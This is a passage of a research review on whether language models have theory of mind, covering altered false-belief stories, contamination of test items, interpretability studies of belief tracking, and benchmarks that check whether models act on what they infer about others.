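Ullman called his alterations trivial, which assumes that people would have no trouble with them. Hu and colleagues report that when Strachan and colleagues tested this assumption, people also did worse on altered stories, although the models did significantly worse than the people.

If a wrong answer on an altered story proved a lack of theory of mind, some of the human participants would lack it too, so failures can't outweigh successes as simply as in the multiplication analogy. But the awkward wording doesn't fully explain the models' errors, because people read the same wording and did better.

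Ullman co-wrote *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* with Hu and another colleague, and the paper concedes part of Kosinski's case. If a test-taker fails because it doesn't know what "transparent" means, or can't apply the concept to a social situation, they would hesitate to attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind. They expect this problem to grow as models improve, because it takes more elaborate stories to make better models fail. These stories have more characters, longer texts and unfamiliar words, and a model may fail because of those demands. Developmental psychologists faced a similar problem, and found signs of theory of mind in young children once they made the tests less demanding in other ways.

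Turning a puppet show into text can itself cause errors. Hu and colleagues imagine adding to the transparent-bag story that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag. Someone watching the scene would learn nothing from this, but a reader assumes that writers mention things for a reason and may conclude that Sam can rely only on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring how people do on every altered test and adding controls for whatever else it requires.

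They also think much of the disagreement arises because researchers don't specify whether a model has to match people's answers or their computations. Most positive claims rest on matching answers, while altered stories are meant to test whether the computation is the same. A model could give the same answers as people on ordinary stories by a different method, and then both sides would be right.

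*All You Need is Sally-Anne* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) is an April Fool's paper that satirises reading too much into model answers that match human ones. It announces a model called "ToM and GeRRI" that does as well as three-year-olds on the Sally-Anne and Smarties tasks, which three-year-olds usually fail. The paper ends with a serious warning that language models are good at recognising patterns, and that people may mistake the resulting scores for understanding.

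Rising scores on altered stories do not settle the question either. Hu and colleagues describe a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. When it fails on a pair of numbers missing from the table, that pair and its product are added, so its score keeps rising although its method never changes. They call the equivalent in language models "training away", where a developer updates a model on the examples that exposed its failures. This is a form of contamination, and writing new items solves it only temporarily, because researchers have to send those items to the company to run the test. Hu and colleagues suggest using openly available models, which stay fixed. Ullman anticipated the problem and declined to publish a systematic set of alterations that developers could train on. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers for the ones he did publish.

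One of Kosinski's results is ambiguous for this reason. His control in which a cousin phones Sam is almost the same as Ullman's alteration with the trusted friend, which davinci-003 had failed. GPT-4 passed, with Sam saying "popcorn" in 99.6% of 1,000 completions. It may have been better at using what Sam had been told, or OpenAI may have trained it on Ullman's examples in the four months after he published them. The training cut-off date Kosinski gives doesn't rule out such training, because outsiders can't check what OpenAI added later.

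### How much can language statistics explain?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid the problem of silent updates. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 of them, from five families, in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They used twelve stories in which one character puts something away and another moves it, while the first is either absent or watching. Each story had sixteen versions, which varied which location was mentioned first and which last, so that a model couldn't succeed by always choosing, say, the most recent one. The versions also varied whether the character in the final sentence "thinks" the object is somewhere or "looks for" it there.

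The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two locations:

log odds = log(probability of the original location) − log(probability of the new location)

A model that tracked beliefs would have positive log odds when the character missed the move and negative log odds when the character saw it. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, and the average model did so 56.4% of the time. The 613 people who took the test in an earlier study were right 82.7% of the time.

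Trott and colleagues also tested whether exposure to language alone could account for the human answers. They predicted people's answers from a model's log odds, then added whether the character had seen the move. This addition improved the prediction for all 41 models, so the log odds had not captured everything that influenced people.

Both people and models were more likely to choose the original location after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the verb affected people about as much as it affected the average model. Trott and colleagues suggest that people often write "John thinks" when John may be wrong, and that a model can learn this association from text. So language statistics may be enough to explain the effect of the verb, but the statistics these models learned don't explain people's sensitivity to what the character saw.

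The verb effect may also explain why davinci-003 did worse after "believes" or "thinks" in all eight of Ullman's altered stories. Asking what a character "thinks" makes a model more likely to answer with the original location, which is right in a false-belief story but wrong in a true-belief control. On tests made up only of false-belief stories, models therefore get some credit for reacting to a verb.

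The result doesn't show that the models rely only on shortcuts, because they all learned from text, and any that had come to track beliefs would have learned to do so from the statistics of language. It is also limited evidence about the best current models. Trott and colleagues left out closed models because their makers disclose too little about the training. Accuracy in the main sample rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. But seven additional models, most of them with 70 billion parameters or more, did no better than the best of the smaller ones, so it isn't safe to extrapolate that trend to larger models.

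### Reasoning models on altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since newer models might have trained on the originals. In several of them, a shoebox labelled "nike shoes" contains toys. The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, Grok 3 mini and Anthropic's Claude, the last both with and without its reasoning mode.

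The reasoning models got most of the stories right. On the ten questions about labels, signs and phone calls, Claude scored ten with reasoning and seven without it. In one story, Jake puts the toys in the box and writes the label himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that the label would override Jake's memory and he would believe the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected itself.

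de Haan and colleagues credit the improvement to robustness and not to a new way of reasoning about minds. On this account, the underlying model can already find the right answer some of the time, and reasoning training makes it find that answer more often. Claude's correction fits this account, though a model that tends to back down when questioned would have done the same. The test is also tiny, with one story per alteration, and Claude without reasoning is not the model as it was before reasoning training. As the researchers acknowledge, a better test would compare reasoning models with their base models over many attempts, to see whether the base models produce the right answers at all.

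No model solved either of two stories in which the returning character should be able to see the object at once. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back into the room, the model must say where he thinks the flower is. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene.

A simpler explanation is that the question is unclear. In Ullman's version of this alteration, the character looks around the room. In the new one, Adu only enters, and the story adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. For a moment he may well think the flower is still on the chest, which is what the models answered. There are no human results for comparison. Claude did call the story a "classic false belief task", so the familiar form may have contributed, but the low scores are weak evidence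 of a failure to track beliefs. The researchers also wrote a version of the question about Mark, but they report no scores for it. It would have been more informative because it doesn't involve eyesight.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce more troubling figures from an earlier benchmark study. One benchmark, ParaphrasedToMi, is a reworded set of stories inspired by the Sally-Anne task, with separate scores for false and true beliefs. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 99.5% on false beliefs and 28.5% on true ones. The six entries that scored above 90% on false beliefs, all versions of o1 or o3-mini, got less than half of the true-belief questions right. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did better on true beliefs (80.5%) than on false ones (38.5%).

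A model that always treated the character as mistaken would score 100% on false beliefs and zero on true ones. o3-mini came close to this pattern, and longer reasoning made it worse. Its true-belief score fell from 65.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 28.5% at its highest. In o1, more reasoning raised the true-belief score from 37% to 49%. Reasoning made some models more reliable on some tests, but on this one it seems to have strengthened o3-mini's tendency to treat the character as mistaken. Both models are old, but their results show that a false-belief score can be misleading without a true-belief score to compare it with.

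### What each explanation would mean for AGI

If scores rose because models recalled test items or developers trained away specific failures, the rise is not evidence that AGI is nearer. The component argument would fail because the tests would not be measuring theory of mind, and the emergence argument would fail because no new ability would have emerged. The indicator argument would be almost as weak, since a model's score would depend mainly on which test items its developer had collected.

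Surface cues weaken even the indicator argument, which requires only that generally capable models score higher, because a model can use simple cues without being very capable. If davinci-002, which solved almost none of Kosinski's final tasks, could reach 70% on the easier original ones, a high score on false-belief stories without controls is weak evidence of general ability.

Regularities of language are harder to dismiss. If AGI only has to give the answers that people give, a rich enough stock of regularities could in principle count as a component of it. But the regularities would have to hold up in situations that few people have written about, where associations like the one between forks and kitchens are most likely to mislead. Regularities weaken the emergence argument more, because a system trained to predict text should pick up patterns in text about minds.

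If the scores reflect belief tracking, this would support the component argument most, because the tests would then measure at least part of what they are meant to. It would also support the emergence argument's claim that models attribute mental states, but not its inference from one unplanned ability to all the others. It would matter less for the indicator argument, since a model could track beliefs well and be poor at almost everything else.

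If de Haan and colleagues are right about reasoning models, scores have risen recently partly because newer models are more reliable at something earlier models could already partly do. This still supports the component argument, because a system that follows Jake's beliefs only half the time does not match people. It supports the indicator argument more, because reasoning training has also improved models' mathematics and programming, and better answers about Jake's shoebox may be one effect of a broader improvement.

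## What happens inside a model when it answers a false-belief question?

A right answer doesn't show how a model reached it, but researchers can look inside open-weight models and examine their parameters and activations. The parameters are numbers that are fixed once training ends. The activations are numbers the model computes for a particular text. At each word or piece of a word, every layer of the network produces a long list of them, which the next layer takes as input.

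### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers run many stories through a model, record its activations, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them, for example, where a character thinks the chocolate is. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two models, each with about seven billion parameters, in which probes could separately identify the character's belief and the true state of the world.

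But a model can contain information without using it. The word "believes" affects the activations of later words, and a probe may detect that effect even if the answer doesn't depend on it. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. They can overwrite some activations with ones recorded from another story (activation patching), delete part of them, or damage some of the parameters. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching shows that something contributes to the answer in a particular set-up, but does not fully explain the model's algorithm.

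### The color of Anna's cup

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses stories even simpler than the Sally-Anne task. In one, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model has to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". Both colors always appear, in random order, so a model can't succeed by copying the only color or the last one.

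The researchers propose that the model handles such stories with two mechanisms. A "value slot" holds a color, and a "router" acts at the end of the question to select whether the model answers with the color Anna believes is correct or the real one. Both are small components of the model's activations, not separate physical parts.

To find the slot, the researchers used an algorithm to search for a component that would change the answer from "blue" to "red" when copied from a story about a red cup into one about a blue cup. They found such a component using questions about belief, and it was 87% to 95% as effective on questions about reality across three families of models. The slot therefore holds the color but not whether the color is believed or real. Yet in one of these models, a probe on the color words perfectly distinguished colors in the sentence about belief from colors in the one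 about reality. The probe result alone might have suggested that the model separates belief from reality at that point.

The router experiment used a second text about a different object in a different color, such as one saying that Ben believes a hat is green. The researchers copied a component from that text into the end of "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real color, red. The model then answered "blue", the color Anna believes the cup to be. If the component had carried a color, the answer would have been "green", but it carried only the selection of belief over reality. This worked in every case, as did the reverse switch from belief to reality. The belief and reality routers were largely separate, since neither had more than 28% of the other's effect.

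A component found by such a search might be able to steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use it. To test this, Steele and colleagues deleted the routers during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, accuracy fell from 96% to zero on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. Deleting a random component of the same size made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the routers.

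None of this required the model to infer a belief, because the text says what Anna believes. In other stories, the model did have to infer one. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer about her belief changed about 99% of the time. The model also stored the inferred color in much the same slot as a stated one. But the researchers did not locate the step where the model infers what Carol believes from what she saw. That step is the part of the task most specific to reasoning about minds, and GPT-5.1's trouble with the See-Know task suggests it is also a weak point.

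Model size affected the results, but so did the prompt. On the stories about Carol, three models with about three billion parameters failed, some because they favored the last color mentioned, while three with seven billion succeeded. But four worked examples in the prompt raised one of the smaller models to 87%, regardless of the order of events, so its earlier failure was due more to the prompt than to a lack of ability. The same method did not fix its failures on the stories that set a belief against reality, where the examples taught it to rely on the order of the sentences.

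### Nested beliefs

Suppose Ben thinks a cup is blue, and Anna knows it is red. A nested question asks what color Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. In a seven-billion-parameter model, Steele and colleagues found that a component trained on ordinary beliefs was 90% as effective on nested ones, which suggests that both use the same slot. In a larger model, they found that the nested question had its own router, which had no effect on ordinary belief questions. A belief about a belief may therefore need only a new router, not a new kind of storage. Each result comes from a single model, and the researchers present the findings as preliminary.

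Even if models reuse the slot, deeper nesting is still hard for them. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used stories in which each level of a nested belief depends on a different event. Four leading models, answering without written reasoning, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20% on fourth-order ones. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92% to 32.5%. Twenty people, who could not reread the stories, got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right.

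Older tests often avoid this difficulty. If four people watch a cake being moved and all know that the others are watching, that one event determines what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks. A study by You and colleagues used a language model to check the test on which GPT-4 matched adults up to the sixth order. It found that none of the test's statements depended on more than three separate events, so the test was probably an easier measure of nested reasoning than "sixth order" suggests.

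The researchers then looked for the source of errors in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They blocked the question and answer from drawing on one paragraph of the story at a time and measured how much less probable the model's answer became. When the model was right, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question usually had the largest effect. But many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect, so the models had used relevant evidence, but for the wrong person's view.

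### Looking back for the answer

The router selects whose version to report, but the model still has to find the right item in the story. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines this step in stories where two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to the paper, the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second. When asked about Carla and her cup, the model retrieves the marker "second" and uses it to look back and fetch "coffee".

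To test this, they wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then copied activations from the end of that text into the end of the original. When they copied from the late layers, the model answered "tea", as expected if it had already retrieved the word. When they copied from the middle layers, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activations must have represented something like "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. It is hard to see how a model that had only memorized an answer or was following a simple word association would do this.

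Some stories also included a sentence stating whether one character could see the other. In these stories, the researchers found a further lookback, in which the model retrieves information from that sentence and uses it to update what the observer knows. They could not establish exactly what it retrieves. Because the sentence states who can see whom, the model also doesn't have to infer this from a scene.

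### Photographs and Python

Markers such as "first" and "second" could be just as useful for tracking which box contains which tool. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested directly whether the machinery behind false-belief answers is specific to minds. They compared three tasks:

- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
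- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck before it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** A Python program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each case the right answer is the old value. The researchers also wrote versions where the right answer is the new value, for instance because Alice watches the truck move or because the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

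They then patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B, one at a time. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. The heads that signaled an outdated belief were largely the same ones that signaled an outdated photograph or copy. Across all heads, the effects of patching in the belief task correlated at .90 with those in the code task and .76 with those in the photograph task.

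The signals could still differ despite the similar patterns, so the researchers took the signal from one task and added it to 22 of these heads during another. On belief questions, the photograph signal moved the answer slightly more than the belief signal did, and the code signal moved it 75% as much. Transfer in other directions was weaker. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph questions and 36% of the code signal's effect on code questions. The tasks share these heads but probably don't use them identically.

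In brain imaging studies of people, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many researchers take as evidence of machinery dedicated to reasoning about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialization in the model, but they do not rule it out. They used only three story templates for beliefs, and their comparison tasks had the same structure, with an old value competing with a new one. The model might use different machinery for a story about why someone told a white lie.

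Other studies also suggest that models handle beliefs with a mechanism they use for other contexts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that a router trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, also worked on others, including beliefs, paintings and the past. Average transfer in the three models ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, where zero is the effect of a random component and one is full control. Beliefs did not stand out from the other contexts. However, the models had only about three billion parameters, and the stories stated every belief outright.

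Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, altered parameters instead of patching activations. They looked for parameters that mattered for Kosinski's tasks but not for predicting ordinary text. Altering at most 0.005% of the parameters lowered one Llama model's average on the tasks from 62% to 49%. They reported whichever alteration did the most harm, which exaggerates the drop, but random alterations had no such effect. The altered models also became worse at repeating a passage accurately, and most did worse on a broad test of academic knowledge. The researchers traced the damage to the way these models represent the positions of words, which the models need for nearly everything.

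Averages can also mislead here because they can hide changes in opposite directions. In another Llama model, the false-belief score on mislabelled containers rose from 87.5% to 96% after the damage, while the score for characters who had been told the truth fell from 89.5% to 66.5%. The damage seems to have made this model more likely to treat everyone as mistaken, which would be surprising if the damage had removed a module for false beliefs.

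*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) disabled the units most associated with theory of mind in 20 models and concluded that understanding what speakers mean depends on some of the same units. The overlap could reflect machinery specific to social reasoning, although general machinery would also explain it.

### Do the findings extend to frontier models?

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues also found lookbacks in Llama 3.1 405B, so the mechanism is not limited to small models. Outside researchers can only check the answers of closed models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o made no errors on the stories about Carol, but it could have used a different mechanism to solve them.

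Whether a model has parameters this sensitive can also depend on its design. Wu and colleagues found none in Jamba, which handles word positions differently but did about as well on Kosinski's tasks as the better Llama models.

The bigger difference is probably that many frontier models reason in writing before they answer, whereas the models in these experiments answer at once. In tests by You and colleagues, turning reasoning on raised average accuracy on fourth-order questions from about 20% to about 60%. Routers and lookbacks may well operate within each reasoning step, but studies of single-word answers can't show how a model organizes a long chain of steps.

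### A new component or a reused one?

The evidence suggests that, on simple stories, the open models answer false-belief questions largely with machinery they also use for questions about outdated photographs and copied lists. This machinery does more than detect surface cues, because it keeps two versions of a fact separate and retrieves the right one. But no study has yet found machinery that a language model uses only for reasoning about minds.

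Reuse reduces how much a pass on a false-belief test adds to the evidence of progress toward AGI. If a model can already say what an old photograph shows, its success with Sally's marble is largely the same progress measured a second time. Machinery used only for reasoning about minds would have been a stronger sign that models had gained a separate part of general intelligence. Reuse does not refute the component argument, though, because if AGI only has to give the answers people give, it doesn't matter whether one mechanism supports several abilities.

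Shared machinery slightly strengthens the indicator argument, because it is a reason to expect false-belief scores to rise along with some other abilities. Those are mainly abilities that involve keeping different versions of a fact separate, which is much narrower than general intelligence. Shared machinery also weakens the emergence argument somewhat. Stories, histories and computer programs all require a reader to track which value holds in which context, so belief tracking may be one use of a skill that models learn because it helps them predict text, rather than a separate ability that emerged without being trained for.

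## Do models use what they infer about minds when they act?

People keep track of what others believe largely because it helps them decide what to do. Someone who knows that Sally will look in the basket can tell her to look in the box instead, or keep quiet as a joke. In false-belief tests, the model only has to predict where Sally will look, and nothing it does afterwards depends on the answer.

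*SimpleToM* (2024) goes further, with stories followed by questions about whether a character is aware of something, what she will do next, and whether what she did was reasonable. To answer the last two, a model has to work out what she knows without being asked to. These two questions are still about someone else's conduct, whereas Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in the position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, tested whether a model adapts its own. They call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to respond rationally to the particular others one is dealing with "functional" theory of mind.

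### An opponent who always plays Rock

In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers had the model predict the opponent's moves, and measured separately how well it played, using a quantity called regret:

regret per round = average points from the best possible reply − average points the model won

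If the opponent always plays Rock, the best reply is Paper, which wins every round. A perfect player therefore has a regret of 0, and a random one has a regret of about 1. The researchers also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always made the best reply to the model's predictions.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
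|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but played only about as well as chance. The distilled version of R1, a reasoning model, played slightly better than the learning program while predicting fewer than two thirds of the moves. But it played worse against an opponent whose moves depended on earlier rounds, and its regret rose to 0.906.

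Riemer and colleagues object that the usual tests presume self-consistency. When a child says that Sally will look in the basket, we assume that the same understanding will guide the child in a game of hide-and-seek. That assumption fails for Llama 2, and it can fail in people too. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes clinical profiles in which people identify others' beliefs correctly but don't use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists treat those cases as exceptions, but nobody knows in advance whether a language model will act on the beliefs it identifies.

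Caution could justify Llama 2's play, but it is a poor explanation for the results in a cooperative game. Choosing the three moves equally often is the Nash equilibrium of Llama 2's game, which no opponent can exploit, and a cautious player might stick to it in case the opponent is setting a trap. In the cooperative game, Mixtral predicted 97% of its partner's moves but had a regret of 2.06 per round. Acting on its predictions would have reduced this to 0.22.

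To find the cause of the failure, the researchers told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. The learning program, which had to learn everything for itself, did better than either. When the researchers removed the record of earlier rounds, the model did worse than random play, even though it still had the opponent's next move and the payoffs. They concluded that it had trouble reasoning about the payoffs. Better inference about the opponent would not have fixed this weakness in decision-making.

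The learning program also gives reason for caution about tests of action in general, because it gets an excellent score for functional theory of mind without having any concept of a mind. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives a similar example from a negotiation game called Coloured Trails. A statistical model trained on records of human play did about as well as a program that reasoned explicitly about the other players. A good test of action therefore has to make success depend on what the other party knows. Three studies from 2026 tried to do this.

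### Choosing the same word without talking

People who must make the same choice without communicating often pick the option that stands out, called a focal point or Schelling point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which the best choice depends on what each player knows about the other. Two copies of a model see the same four words and win only if they choose the same one. In one example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

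- If each knows the other's profession, the expected choice is "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, it is "scalpel". The surgeon has little else to go on, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows, it is "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

The prompts state who knows what and that both players are aware of it. The researchers ran 90 games with each of 14 models, using ten pairs of professions and three styles of prompt. Most of the models were open and had 1 to 31 billion parameters, and the strongest was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

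Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models succeeded in 20% to 30% of games. When neither knew, these models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and even then most succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled in these games without that instruction. For comparison, two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of sixteen, or about 6%.

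Rocca and colleagues did not test people, which matters most for the games where neither player knows anything. "Bicycle" is the odd one out, but "stitches" also stands out because it is the only word connected to two of the others. Pairs of people might well disagree about which is more obvious, so the low scores on these games are weak evidence that models fail to understand minds.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score should also be discounted somewhat, because the model wrote the word lists and may have found its own associations unusually easy to recognise. It also played with a copy of itself, but so did the models that failed. Even with a copy as its partner, a model playing the tailor still had to pass over "fabric" in favour of somebody else's word.

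The researchers examined the models' written reasoning to find out why coordination failed. One model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew the tailor's profession and chose "fabric", although its prompt said that the surgeon did not know. When only one player was informed, the most common error was misstating or ignoring what the partner knew. In many other games, the model described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to coordinate. Rocca and colleagues therefore see two weaknesses, one in keeping track of knowledge and one in acting on it.

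The evidence for this division is fairly weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the errors, and the researchers have not yet measured how well its judgments agree with people's. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its choice. And a model that contradicts a plain sentence in the prompt could just as easily have misread the sentence as misunderstood the surgeon.

### Making Olivia believe something false

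Theory of mind also lets people plan how to change what someone thinks. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes this ability from predicting what that person will do. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested the planning ability by reversing the Sally-Anne task. The model receives a list of goals and must achieve them by moving people and objects, without persuading anyone in conversation.

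One example given to the human participants has three goals: Olivia must believe the laptop is in the break room, she must be in the cafeteria, and the laptop must be in the reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception. If the laptop is moved before she leaves, she sees it go and won't believe it is still in the break room.

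The study had 600 tasks in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, and 440 of them required at least one false belief. Some required a belief about another character's belief. For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goals had already been met and asked the models questions about it. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. Forty people did the acting version with a mouse after passing two practice tasks.

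| Test-taker | False-belief tasks passed by acting | Same tasks passed by answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering but did less than half as well as GPT-5 at acting. Ranking these models by their answers would have been a poor guide to which one could manage Olivia. GPT-5's performance did not differ significantly between the two versions.

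GPT-5 also beat the human participants, but their 55% is probably a low estimate of what an attentive adult can do. The participants were paid online workers using an unfamiliar interface, and people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. The participants' success rates also varied less from one setting to another than those of the stronger models.

GPT-5 had equal averages on the two versions, but it may not have used the same knowledge in both. On 136 of the 440 tasks, it passed one version and failed the other. It failed to act correctly on 27% of the tasks whose questions it got wrong, compared with 20% of all tasks, so wrong answers only weakly predicted failures to act correctly. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks in an agentic format. Occasional slips in either version would produce much the same pattern, and running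 each task several times would help distinguish these explanations.

Pairing tasks with questions also helps show what went wrong for the others. On 172 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could say what everyone believed after a finished sequence of events but could not produce a sequence with the required result. That looks more like weak planning than weak inference, especially since success fell as the number of goals rose.

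Poor general planning cannot be the whole problem, though. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, passed about 88% of the tasks that involved only true beliefs, so it could operate the environment and carry out short plans. But it passed only one of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. To create a false belief, a model has to control what a character witnesses, which requires both theory of mind and a stricter order of moves. A useful control would be a task with the same ordering constraints but no beliefs, such as photographing the laptop before moving it.

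### A picture frame on the wrong cabinet

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of agents in a simulated house. The agents have different private information, cannot enter every room, and can send very few messages. They succeed if the objects and furniture end up as required. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another one knows, so the same task yields separate scores for acting and answering.

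In one task, three agents have to put a picture frame on the right cabinet in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows which cabinet it is but cannot enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows the frame is in a closet but cannot enter it. Agent 2 knows neither fact. Agent 0 should have told a partner about the cabinet immediately, but it worked on other parts of the task, and Agent 1 guessed a cabinet and sent Agent 2 to the wrong one. Agent 0 sent the correct information on turn 16, when Agent 2 had no messages left and the episode was nearly over.

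The benchmark has 300 such tasks, which an AI agent wrote. To make them difficult, the researchers gave the agent examples that leading models had mostly failed. The examples for the "hard" half had a higher proportion of failures than those for the "standard" half. The researchers ran each task three times with each of seven models. The table shows the average success rate on a single run.

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
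|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three runs, while the models averaged 45% on the questions. This compares a three-run score with a single-run score. On single runs, the models averaged about 5% on the tasks, which is still about 40 points below their average on the questions.

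On the standard tasks, however, the gap mostly disappears. Only o3 and GPT-5.4 mini did better at answering than at acting, and both Gemini models did clearly worse at answering. Much of the difference between the hard and standard tasks is probably because the researchers selected hard examples that models had failed to carry out, which makes the tasks harder to complete but not necessarily harder to answer questions about. The results show that some tasks exist where models know more than they use, but not how common such tasks are. The sample is also small, since the percentages fit 40 tasks in each half, not the full 150.

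No people attempted the tasks. As a baseline, the researchers ran every candidate task with all the private information revealed to every agent, and discarded the task if the agents still failed. This shows that the models could find the closet and pick up the frame. But revealing everything also removes the need to ration messages and decide what to do first, so if models fail when the information is private, the control can't show whether they had trouble modelling a partner or planning under constraints.

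The researchers examined 40 failures by hand and classified 37 as breakdowns in handling who knew what. That label can overstate the role of theory of mind, as Agent 0's late message shows. Agent 0 may not have realised that its partners lacked the information, or it may have realised this and finished its other jobs first. Questions asked at the end of the episode can't establish what it understood on turn 4. *ToMAS* (2026) points out more generally that some coordination failures are problems with protocols, tools or system design.

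### Poor inference or poor execution?

*Agentic Large Language Models* gives three possible explanations for the gap. A model may lack the ability, have it but use it only when prompted, or represent beliefs internally without using them to choose its actions.

The first explanation fits the Haiku models, which could neither answer the questions nor produce false beliefs, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 84% of the question sets right. Rocca and colleagues' game provides some evidence for the second explanation, since a hint to consider the other player's knowledge helped when neither player was informed. The second explanation would also fit Ullman's altered stories, in which models treated a character as mistaken because the text resembled a false-belief test. A model that recognises the form of the test may reason about beliefs only when it sees that form, and a task with a picture frame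 and three agents gives no sign that beliefs matter. But a prompt is not always enough, since Llama 3 fell short in Riemer and colleagues' experiment even when it knew the opponent's next move.

A similar intervention would help explain the failures in the 2026 tests. Researchers could tell Agent 0 on its first turn that its partners don't know which cabinet to use. If it then told them, that would mean it had earlier failed to infer what they didn't know, or at least to pay attention to it. If it still went on with its other jobs, the problem would be in its planning. None of the three studies tried this.

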